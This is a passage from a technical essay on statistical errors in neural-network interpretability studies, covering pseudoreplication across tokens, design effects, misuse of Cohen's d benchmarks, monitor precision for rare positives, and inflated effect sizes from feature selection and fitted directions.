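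Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example in which two rats are measured ten times each to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Testing all 20 measurements gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while testing the two rats' averages gives 0.287. Further measurements would improve the estimate of each rat's average but would not increase the number of rats. Lazic also notes that no two rats are exactly alike, so a researcher who puts one in each condition can always get a significant difference by taking enough measurements.

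The loss of information depends on how similar the repeated measurements are. For activations, a simple model is

token value = condition average + document effect + token effect

All tokens in a document share its document effect, while the token effect varies independently from token to token. If these effects have variances σ_b² and σ_w², the intraclass correlation is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

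It is 0 if tokens from the same document are no more alike than tokens from different documents, and 1 if all the tokens in a document have the same value.

Let σ² be the total variance and m the number of tokens per document. The sum of a document's tokens has a variance made up of m individual variances, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². The total is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the document's average, and averaging over k independent documents divides it by k:

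variance of the condition average = (σ² / km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for km independent tokens. The second is the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced for samples of people drawn in groups, such as households. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

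With 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 500,000 tokens carry about as much information as 9,800 independent observations. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Factor by which t is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 83,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 50.9 | 9,800 | 7.1 |
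| 0.5 | 250.5 | 2,000 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 22.4 |

Suppose each condition has a sample like this, ρ is 0.1, and the token-level d is 0.02. A test that treats all tokens as independent gives a t of 10 and a p of about 10⁻²³. Correcting for the dependence between tokens gives a t of 1.4 and a p of 0.16. If the true difference were zero, the uncorrected test would still give a p below 0.05 about 78% of the time.

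Longer documents would increase the effective sample size only slightly, because it cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 10,000 here, however large m becomes. Doubling the length of every document would raise it from about 9,800 to 9,900, whereas doubling the number of documents would double it. In real text, nearby tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones do, so a single ρ is an approximation.

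### Evidence from biology and model evaluation

Biologists have studied the same structure in single-cell experiments, which measure gene activity in thousands of cells from a few donors. Here cells correspond to tokens and donors to documents. Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor for the difference between two averages in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*. With 1,000 cells per donor and a ρ of only 0.05, the variance of that difference is about 50 times what it would be if the cells were independent. *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* reports that p-values around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are not unusual in comparisons of half a dozen samples, and attributes them to treating cells as replicates.

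In *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (2021), Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld measured the resulting false positives in simulated data with no difference between conditions. A common method that ignores which person each cell came from gave a p below 0.05 in 56% of tests with 50 cells per person. With 500 cells per person, the rate was 86% to 89%, and increasing the number of people from 5 to 40 per group did not reduce it. When they added a random effect for each person, which plays the same role as the document effect above, the rate was close to 5% with ten or more people per group. Averaging each person's cells also prevented excess false positives, but it was more conservative, with a rate of about 2%.

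Such errors have been common in published work. Lazic examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of papers, and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of these studies, and only 22% replicated the correct unit.

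In research on language models, the clearest treatment of correlated data is Miller's (2024) *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which concerns benchmark scores. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. To compute one, a researcher subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the deviations within each cluster (here, a passage) and squares each total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The method does not require an estimate of ρ.

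Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. The ratio varies too much between datasets for a researcher to assume a value.

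The same calculation works for activations if each document is a cluster and there are enough clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as a standard minimum, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. A simpler method is to reduce each document to one number and use documents as the observations, as Ma and colleagues did by taking each latent's maximum. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) similarly advises engineers to summarise each independent run with one number, because a million data packets from one network simulation are not a million experiments.

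### Templates, repeated runs and overlapping chunks

Even with one value per text, the texts may not be independent, because researchers often generate prompts by inserting different names or objects into a few templates. If 1,000 prompts come equally from ten templates and ρ within a template is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 20.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this reasoning to model-generated text. It treats the prompt, not the individual response, as the unit of inference because responses to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. For one measurement, treating rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

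The design effect above assumes that each document or template belongs to only one condition. If every template appears in both conditions, its effect cancels, as in a paired comparison, and a test that ignores the templates may overestimate the uncertainty. But the difference between conditions may be larger in some templates than in others, and ten templates provide little information about how it would vary across new ones.

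Whether repeated measurements count as independent evidence depends on the intended conclusion. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* argues, in reply to Lazic and colleagues, that repeated measurements of one mouse are not independent evidence about mice in general, even when the mouse receives each treatment several times. Likewise, 1,000 prompts generated from ten templates can establish a difference for those templates, but a claim about a grammatical rule or a type of reasoning needs more templates.

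When a model processes the same text twice with the same settings, its activations are the same apart from small numerical differences. Running every text ten times would therefore multiply t by about 3.2 without adding any information.

Sampled answers can be almost as repetitive. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between repeated direct estimates from the model Qwen3-8B, so two repeats gave only as much information as 1.015 independent estimates. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) analysed 287,996 observations with nested random effects and found that responses to identical prompts were effectively deterministic.

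Repetition can distort effect sizes too. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), models answered questions from psychology experiments at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random their responses are. At low temperatures the answers varied little, so dividing by their spread produced standardised effects as large as 21.6. No effect in the human studies used for comparison exceeded 2.0. The spread reflected how consistently a model repeated itself rather than variation among people.

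The components being compared can also be statistically dependent. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares two groups of attention heads, the units that carry information between token positions. Heads in the same layer share inputs, so the paper's permutation test shuffles group labels only within layers.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a study of literary style in the early language model GPT-2, has several of these problems. It compares the model's neuron activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on imitations written by GPT-4. Enkhbayar cut each set of about 14,000 words into overlapping 512-token chunks, 156 from Melville and 153 from the imitations, and averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk. Of the 32,768 neurons tested for a difference between the two sets, 27,122 had a p-value below 0.05.

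Neighbouring chunks share some of the same tokens, so they are not independent. The stated overlap is 128 tokens, which would yield only about 50 chunks from 14,000 words. The reported counts would fit chunks that start every 128 tokens and share three quarters of their text with the next. All the chunks in one condition also come from a single story, so the comparison is similar to one between two rats. With enough chunks, almost any two bodies of text would differ on most neurons. The test cannot show whether the differences reflect literary prose in general, Melville's writing or this particular story.

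The paper describes a Bonferroni threshold of about 10⁻⁸, but its headline count uses 0.05. With these numbers of chunks, any |d| above about 0.22 would pass that test. The paper also reports its maximum d inconsistently, as 1.4 in the abstract and main text but 3.12 in the tables. The p-value listed for the top neuron, below 10⁻¹⁵, would be compatible with either.

### When p-values are still useful

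A significance test is most useful when chance could plausibly explain the result. With ten independent stimuli per condition, a feature with no true difference would still show a d of at least 0.5 in either direction about 28% of the time. A researcher who saw only a d of 0.5 might take it seriously, but its p-value of about 0.28 means that noise could easily produce a difference that large. Even a d of 0.94 would only just reach p = 0.05, and chance would be a still more plausible explanation if the feature had been chosen as the best of many.

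Tests are also useful when the null hypothesis could be true, for example in a control with randomly assigned labels. If far more than 5% of the p-values from such a control fall below 0.05, the analysis is flawed, and unrecognised dependence is a likely cause.

A large p-value can still be informative in a large sample. Suppose a feature has a t of 0.5 with a million independent texts per condition. Its estimated d is 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.0035, which excludes all but very small differences in the feature's average between the two conditions. With ten texts per condition, the same t would give an interval from about −0.65 to 1.1, which includes large differences in either direction.

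## How large is a large effect size?

A significance test on a large sample can show that a feature's averages differ, but a researcher must still judge whether the difference is large. Many papers do this by comparing d with benchmarks from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen chose these values for research on people, and they are a poor guide to activations.

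### Where the benchmarks came from

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, explain how Cohen chose his values for small, medium and large effects. He wanted a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and used examples such as the heights of women and men to set it at 0.5. He set a small effect at 0.2, noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect at 0.8, the same distance above medium. He did not review the effects that psychologists had found, and he described the values as somewhat arbitrary.

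Cohen's benchmarks were mainly meant for planning studies. Researchers must assume an effect size to work out how many participants a study needs, and Cohen preferred them to take it from earlier results in the same field. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes him recommending the benchmarks "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available".

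The usual benchmarks for small, medium and large effects do not fit all of psychology either. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology. Schäfer and Schwarz compared 900 published effects with 93 from preregistered studies. The median correlation was 0.36 for the published effects and 0.16 for the preregistered ones, or d values of about 0.77 and 0.32 for groups of equal size. An effect's importance also depends on the outcome being measured. Lakens points out that a treatment that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1.

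Interpretability researchers use the labels anyway. Ma and colleagues report that their top 100 latents had a mean d between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset, and call this range medium to large.

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an absolute d of 0.8 as the cut-off when looking for neurons related to personality. They gave models 1,000 prompts describing a person high in a trait and 1,000 describing a person low in it. In one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40.5% of the 14,336 neurons passed the cut-off for openness. The average across five traits was 29%, and in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 40%. When about a third of neurons have a "large" effect, the label does little to identify the few that are specific to a trait.

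### What d means for overlap and accuracy

A researcher can instead convert d into a measure of how well a feature separates the two conditions. Suppose the feature's values are normally distributed in both conditions, with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ > μ₂.

The AUC is the probability that a random text from condition 1 has a higher value than a random text from condition 2, counting ties as half. The difference between two independent normal values is also normal, here with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance 2σ². The probability that this difference is above zero is therefore

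AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ√2) ) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the variances differ, the formula still holds with d′ in place of d, because the difference then has twice the average variance.

Now suppose a monitor has to classify one text at a time, and the two conditions are equally common. The best threshold is the midpoint between the means, where the two curves cross. It is d/2 standard deviations from each mean, so the monitor is right with probability

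best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

The overlap is the area that lies under both curves. It consists of the two tails on the wrong side of the midpoint, each with an area of Φ(−d/2):

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

| d | AUC | Overlap | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 69% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 32% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 13% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 1.2% | 99.4% |

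Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a feature with a "large" d of 0.8 still misclassifies about one text in three.

Above a d of about 5, accuracy can rise by at most 0.6 percentage points. The error rate is about 6 in 1,000 at a d of 5, 2 in 10,000 at 7 and 3 in 10 million at 10. A study with 2,000 texts would probably observe no errors at a d of 7 or 10. The calculated difference between those two error rates comes from assuming a normal curve where the study has almost no data.

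### Good separation can still mean mostly false alarms

These accuracies apply when the two conditions are equally common, as they are in most contrast datasets. A deployed monitor may need to detect something much rarer, and the relevant measure is then precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

Suppose a feature has a d of 3 and one text in 10,000 is positive. With the threshold at the midpoint, the monitor flags 93.3% of positive texts and 6.7% of the others. In 10,000 texts it would produce, on average, 0.93 correct flags and 668 false ones, so only about 0.14% of its flags would be correct.

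Raising the threshold to four standard deviations above the negative mean raises the share of correct alarms to a third, but the monitor then misses 84% of the positive texts. If d were 5, the monitor would catch 84% of the positive texts at this threshold, and 73% of its alarms would be correct.

For rare positives, a d above 5 can still be an improvement if the values for negative texts follow a normal curve far into the tail. A small departure from that curve undoes most of the benefit. Suppose a feature has a d of 10, except that one negative text in 1,000 produces values as high as the positive texts do. These exceptions barely change the standard deviation, so d falls only to about 9.7, but they cause ten false alarms for every correct one, and precision is about 9%.

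### A small d for a perfectly specific latent

Cohen's d can also make a useful feature look weak. Suppose an SAE latent has a value of 10 on 5% of reasoning texts and is zero on all other texts, including every web text. Its average on reasoning texts is 0.5, and its variance there is 10² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75. On web texts its variance is zero. With equal groups,

d = 0.5 / √(4.75/2) ≈ 0.32

This effect is small by Cohen's benchmarks, even though only reasoning texts activate the latent. The value is low because the latent activates on only 5% of reasoning texts.

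More generally, if a latent is active at a fixed value on a share p of one condition and never on the other,

d = √( 2p / (1 − p) )

The height of the activation cancels out, so d for such a latent depends only on how often it is active (p), and it reaches 0.8 only when p is about 24%. Ranking by d therefore favours latents that respond to something common in a condition. A latent that activated on every proof by contradiction and nothing else might still rank low among candidate reasoning features.

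However, a latent that activates on none of 1,000 web texts may still activate on others. That result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true activation rate of up to about 0.3%. If only one text in 10,000 were a reasoning text, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 600 false positives for every true positive.

The conversions from d also fail for sparse data. For this latent, the normal formulas give an AUC of 0.59 and an accuracy of 56%, but the true values are 0.525 and 52.5%. The results of Ma and colleagues show a similar gap. In one configuration, the 100 latents they selected by AUC had a mean d of 0.83 and a mean AUC of 0.667. The normal formula would give about 0.72 for that d, while a latent that is either off or at a fixed value, and always off on web text, would have an AUC of 0.63. (Their printed definition of AUC also gives no credit for ties, which would lower the result for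 latents that are often zero in both conditions, although standard software counts a tie as half.)

### A huge d for a tiny change

The opposite problem arises when a feature hardly varies within each condition. Suppose it averages 10.03 in one condition and 10.00 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both. Then

d = 0.03 / 0.003 = 10

The feature separates the conditions almost perfectly, but its value changes by only 0.3%, so its d of 10 does not mean it responds strongly. The raw size of the change matters because later layers receive the unstandardised activation.

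*Topoformer* reports a less extreme case. It compares activations on two sets of 38 sentences, such as sentences about animate and inanimate things. Many units were strongly selective, and the colour scale on the maps of these units runs to p-values of 10⁻¹⁰, which would require a d of about 1.7 with so few sentences. Yet the units' average activations for the two kinds of sentence were highly correlated, as they were in standard transformers. The paper describes the selectivity as "small yet distinct deviations" from a shared pattern.

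Very large values also occur in studies of model behavior, not just activations. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for the effect of adding worked examples to a prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, from 0.525 to 0.866, but d was so large because the model failed in nearly the same way on every run without examples. The paper advises readers not to treat 10.98 as a precise quantity.

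*Rerouting Connection* (2025), which uses computer vision to compare ancient writing systems, reports effect sizes up to 8.36 for similarity scores that can only lie between 0 and 1. It attributes these values partly to tight clustering within groups, but still treats their size as support for its hypothesis about which scripts are related. Tight clustering makes the difference between groups easier to detect without making the scripts more alike.

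### Why d is often so large in neural networks

In psychology, part of the spread within a group is measurement error, because the same person may answer differently on different days. This error makes d smaller by increasing its denominator. Activations are repeatable, so they have no such error, but this explains only a modest part of the difference in d. If error accounted for 30% of the variance in a psychological measure, removing it would raise d by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

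The choice of inputs can greatly change d. Participants in an experiment differ in ways that the researcher cannot remove, whereas prompts can be almost identical. Suppose a feature rises by 1 when a request changes from harmless to harmful. If its standard deviation is 5 across varied requests, d is 0.2. If every request uses the same template and only a name changes, the standard deviation might be 0.1, and d would be 10 even though the feature still rises by 1.

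Zheng and colleagues' prompts had some of this uniformity. Each used a fixed template to combine a question with one of 80 descriptions for the relevant end of the trait. Every prompt ended with the same words, and they read the activations at the last token, so differences in the final word added nothing to the spread. This may be one reason so many neurons exceeded 0.8.

### Averaging over tokens

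Researchers can also increase d by averaging, without changing the model or the texts. Suppose every text has T tokens and the same intraclass correlation ρ between them. Replacing each text's tokens with their average leaves the gap between the conditions unchanged, but it divides the variance by T and multiplies it by the design effect, 1 + (T − 1)ρ. Taking the square root gives the effect on d:

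d between texts = d between tokens × √( T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ) )

With 100 tokens per text and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is √(100/5.95), or about 4.1. A d of 0.5 between tokens therefore becomes 2.05 between texts. The table gives the d between texts for other values, with the d between tokens fixed at 0.5.

| Tokens per text | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
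| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.05 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

If ρ is above zero, the factor cannot exceed 1/√ρ, however long the texts are, because averaging cancels the variation among tokens within a text but not the variation between texts.

Both values of d are correct, but they describe different tasks. If the activations in the example are normally distributed, a monitor that reads a single token would be right about 60% of the time, and one that averages over the whole text about 85%. A d of 2.05 would be misleading for a system that must decide after each token. Two papers can also report very different values of d for the same feature because one used longer texts.

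The larger d does not come with more evidence, because its t-statistic equals the one for tokens after correction for their dependence.

### Other ways to measure the difference

Several alternatives avoid some of these problems. The raw difference is the gap between the two averages, in the feature's own units. AUC depends only on which values are higher, not on how much higher they are. Cliff's delta carries the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the probability that a random value from condition 1 is the higher of the two, minus the probability that it is the lower:

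Cliff's delta = 2 × AUC − 1

Researchers can also compare how often an SAE latent is active in two conditions. The firing-rate ratio is the share of texts that activate the latent in one condition divided by the share in the other. This ratio would be infinite if the latent were never active in the second condition, so Ma and colleagues add 0.01 to both shares.

The table applies these measures to four invented features. Feature A is the latent that equals 10 on 5% of one condition and zero otherwise. Feature B is the one that moves from 10.00 to 10.03. Feature C is normally distributed with means of 12 and 10 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Feature D is a latent that equals 10 on 60% of one condition and 20% of the other.

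| Feature | Raw difference | d | AUC | Cliff's delta | Firing-rate ratio (with 0.01 added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.03 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.9 |

Feature D ranks first by raw difference, B by d and AUC, and A by firing-rate ratio. The order of C and D also differs between d and AUC.

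Of these measures, only the raw difference shows how little feature B moves. Its weakness, again, is that features have different scales. Zheng and colleagues combined it with d because they worried that d alone would admit too many neurons. They required an absolute d above 0.8 and a raw difference in the top 0.5%, which left about 70 neurons per layer in Llama. The selection depended mostly on the raw difference. In the two cases they plotted, which were the noisiest, the threshold on d removed only 1% to 4% of the neurons that had passed the raw-difference threshold.

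For Qwen, they lowered the threshold on d to 0.3 because the differences between conditions were generally weaker than in Llama. But in the layers for which they give counts, a larger share of neurons had a d above 0.8 in Qwen than in Llama. Both could be true if the raw differences in Qwen were smaller and its neurons' activations varied less within each condition.

AUC and Cliff's delta are less sensitive to extreme values than d is, and they stop growing once the two conditions no longer overlap. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports how changing the personality prompt affected a measure of communication between agents in a team. The d for GPT-4o (−12.39) was nearly twice as large as the d for Grok-3 (−6.92), but Cliff's delta was −1.00 for both because neither model's scores overlapped between the two conditions. For DeepSeek V3.1, where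 separation was incomplete, d was −1.86 and Cliff's delta was −0.78. Neither AUC nor d accounts for how rare the positive texts are, so precision can be very low even when AUC is high.

The firing-rate ratio is high for selective latents such as feature A, but it doesn't measure how strongly they activate and is unstable when they are rarely active. The added constant determines the ratio for feature A, which would rise from 6 to 51 if the constant were 0.001 instead of 0.01.

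Ma and colleagues repeated their selection in one configuration using AUC and the firing-rate ratio, and both resulting sets overlapped substantially with the set chosen by d. This overlap is weaker evidence that the measures agree than it appears, because both alternatives also required a latent to have a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6. Feature A would fail the AUC requirement, as would any latent that is silent on web text and active on fewer than 20% of reasoning texts. The sets chosen by AUC and by firing-rate ratio had the same mean d and the same mean AUC to three decimal places, which suggests that few latents beyond the chosen 100 met the requirements and that the choice of ranking made little difference.

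## Can a large effect size come from selection or fitting alone?

The conversions from d to overlap and accuracy assume that the researcher fixed the feature before looking at the data. Researchers often search thousands of features for those with the largest d, or compute a direction from a set of activations and then project those same activations onto it. Either procedure can produce a large effect size from pure noise.

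### Picking the best of many features

If a feature has the same normal distribution in both conditions, its true d is zero. With n texts per condition, its sample d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). For 50 texts per condition, that standard deviation is 0.2, so the sample d of a single such feature would rarely exceed 0.4.

A researcher who ranks 16,384 SAE latents is looking at the most extreme of that many such values. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked latent has a d of about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is large by Cohen's benchmark, even though none of the latents distinguishes the conditions. The table gives slightly more exact values.

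| Texts per condition | Standard deviation of d | Typical best of 16,384 | Average of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Chance selection cannot explain Ma and colleagues' results, because with 1,000 texts per condition, the mean d of their top 100 latents was at least five times what noise would produce.

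The largest d that noise produces depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of features. With 1,000 texts per condition, searching 34 million noise features instead of 16,384 would raise the best d only from 0.18 to about 0.25. But n has to be the effective sample size. If reusing templates reduced n from 1,000 to 20, the best noise feature would typically have a d above 1.

These figures assume that the features are independent. Positive correlations between them would lower the expected maximum, because the search would cover fewer distinct features.

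Selection also inflates the d of features that do respond to the contrast. Suppose true values of d are normally distributed across features, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The expected d on fresh texts is then

expected d = observed d × τ² / (τ² + 2/n)

If τ is 0.2 and there are 50 texts per condition, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the multiplier is one half. The best of 16,384 features would have an observed d of about 1.1, but only about 0.56 on new texts. With 1,000 texts per condition, the multiplier is 0.95, so the best feature's d would be only about 5% lower on new texts.

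### Fitting a direction to noise

The effect size along a difference-in-means direction can be inflated far more, because the direction combines chance differences from every dimension of the activation vector.

Suppose each condition has n activation vectors, all drawn independently from the same multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances. There is no true difference between the conditions, but the sample averages m₁ and m₂ will differ by chance, and the fitted direction is

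v = m₁ − m₂

Each average has covariance Σ/n, so v has covariance 2Σ/n. Projecting the same data onto v gives a gap between the projected averages of

(m₁ − m₂) · v = |v|²

The gap is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. In every dimension, v points towards whichever condition happened to have the higher average, so all the chance differences add up. The expected gap is (2/n) tr Σ.

The variance of the projected values within a condition is about vᵀΣv, which has an expected value of (2/n) tr(Σ²). Dividing the expected gap by the square root of this variance gives

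in-sample d ≈ √(2/n) × tr Σ / √tr(Σ²) = √(2 × PR / n)

where PR is the participation ratio:

PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, it is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in every direction. The approximation for d is best when PR is large, because |v|² and vᵀΣv then stay close to their expected values.

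With 4,096 dimensions of equal variance and 100 examples per condition, fitting alone would produce a d of √(8,192/100), or about 9. With a PR of 50, d is 1. The table gives d for other cases.

| Participation ratio | 10 examples per condition | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 29 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

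On held-out data the inflation disappears. The chance differences in a new sample are unrelated to v, so the new gap is as likely to be negative as positive, and its expected value is zero. (With 100 held-out examples per condition, d would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Because d′ ignores the sign, it would average about 0.11.)

The derivation assumes independent groups, but many steering datasets contain matched pairs. If the two members of a pair have correlation r in every dimension, much of the chance variation cancels in m₁ − m₂, and the in-sample d falls to √(2(1 − r)PR/n). A correlation of 0.9 would reduce a d of 9 to about 2.9.

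When there is a true difference, both the signal and the noise contribute. Suppose there are p dimensions of equal variance, and the conditions are truly Δ standard deviations apart along the best direction. Then

in-sample d ≈ √(Δ² + 2p/n)

held-out d ≈ Δ² / √(Δ² + 2p/n)

With a Δ of 3, 50 dimensions and 100 examples per condition, the in-sample effect size is 3.2 and the held-out effect size is 2.8. With 4,096 dimensions, they are 9.5 and 0.9. The conditions are equally far apart in both cases, but with 4,096 dimensions the fitted direction is mostly noise, so it misses most of the difference between conditions in new examples.

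### How many dimensions do activations use?

How much fitting inflates the effect size therefore depends on the participation ratio, which is usually far below the width of the network. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small transformers with a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. With 100 examples per condition, fitting to noise would give a d of about 0.45 in the middle layers and 1.2 at the last. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports higher participation ratios for tables of token vectors of the same width, about 98 to 107 averaged over the first five layers.

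The ratio that matters for a contrast is the one for variation within its own conditions, so a value from general text may not apply to a set of similar prompts. It is also hard to estimate from a small sample. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that a covariance matrix computed from N examples has a rank of at most N − 1, which limits any estimate of dimension based on it. For normally distributed data, the estimate is approximately

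estimated PR ≈ 1 / (1/PR + 1/N)

With 200 examples in total and 4,096 equally variable dimensions, the estimated PR would be about 190. The formula would then predict that fitting produces a d of about 2, when it would really produce 9. If the true PR were 50, the estimate would be 40 and the error would hardly matter.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met the same problem with brain scans, which record activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) named it circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

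In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, the researchers selected voxels that differed significantly between any two conditions. Then they divided the scans in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy. It did about as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

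The researchers split the data only after using all of it to select voxels, so they had picked voxels whose chance differences were consistent across both halves. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the circular analysis had made a real effect and a spurious one look alike. With the corrected selection, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

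Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selection and fitting as the same error. A fitted direction gives each voxel or neuron a weight, and selection is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. With enough weights, a classifier can fit any set of labels. For example, a flat boundary can perfectly separate 100 points in 100 dimensions however they are labeled, unless the points are arranged in a special way. A researcher with 200 examples from a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has far more freedom to fit, because the dimensions greatly outnumber the examples.

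A strict significance threshold during selection does not remove selection bias. In one simulation, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. The researchers located the region by testing A against D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measured response to A.

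Their remedy is to select on one set of data and measure on another. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by dividing it into parts, holding out each in turn and repeating the entire selection on the rest. For a difference-in-means direction, this means recomputing v without the held-out part and measuring d only on that part's projections. The model doesn't need to be run again, since the activations are already on disk.

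Researchers can sometimes avoid splitting the data by selecting on a quantity unrelated to the one they measure. For example, they could choose latents by their total activity across both conditions and then test the difference. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that this fails when the conditions have different amounts of data. The average for the condition with less data is noisier, so selecting for a high total favours latents that are high in that condition by chance. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also rejects the claim that using data twice always invalidates inference. Validity depends on whether the selection and the result are statistically dependent when there is no effect.

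The 2009 paper found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging studies published in five leading journals in 2008. It did not conclude that all these studies were wrong, because the distortion could be small or irrelevant to the main claim. The paper started a debate, and five researchers from different sides later compared their positions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed about whether papers should ever report them. Thomas Nichols, one of the five, noted that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows, which the formulas for Δ also imply.

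They also noted that whether two datasets are independent depends on the intended claim. Testing a claim about people in general requires data from new people, but new scans of the same people are enough to test a claim about those people. Likewise, held-out tokens from the same documents are a weak test of a claim about other documents, because they share the chance peculiarities of the original documents.

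Held-out data protects against chance differences but doesn't remove confounds. If one condition contains the word "wait" more often, the held-out texts will have the same imbalance, and even a randomly initialised network may separate the conditions.

### Shuffled labels as a baseline

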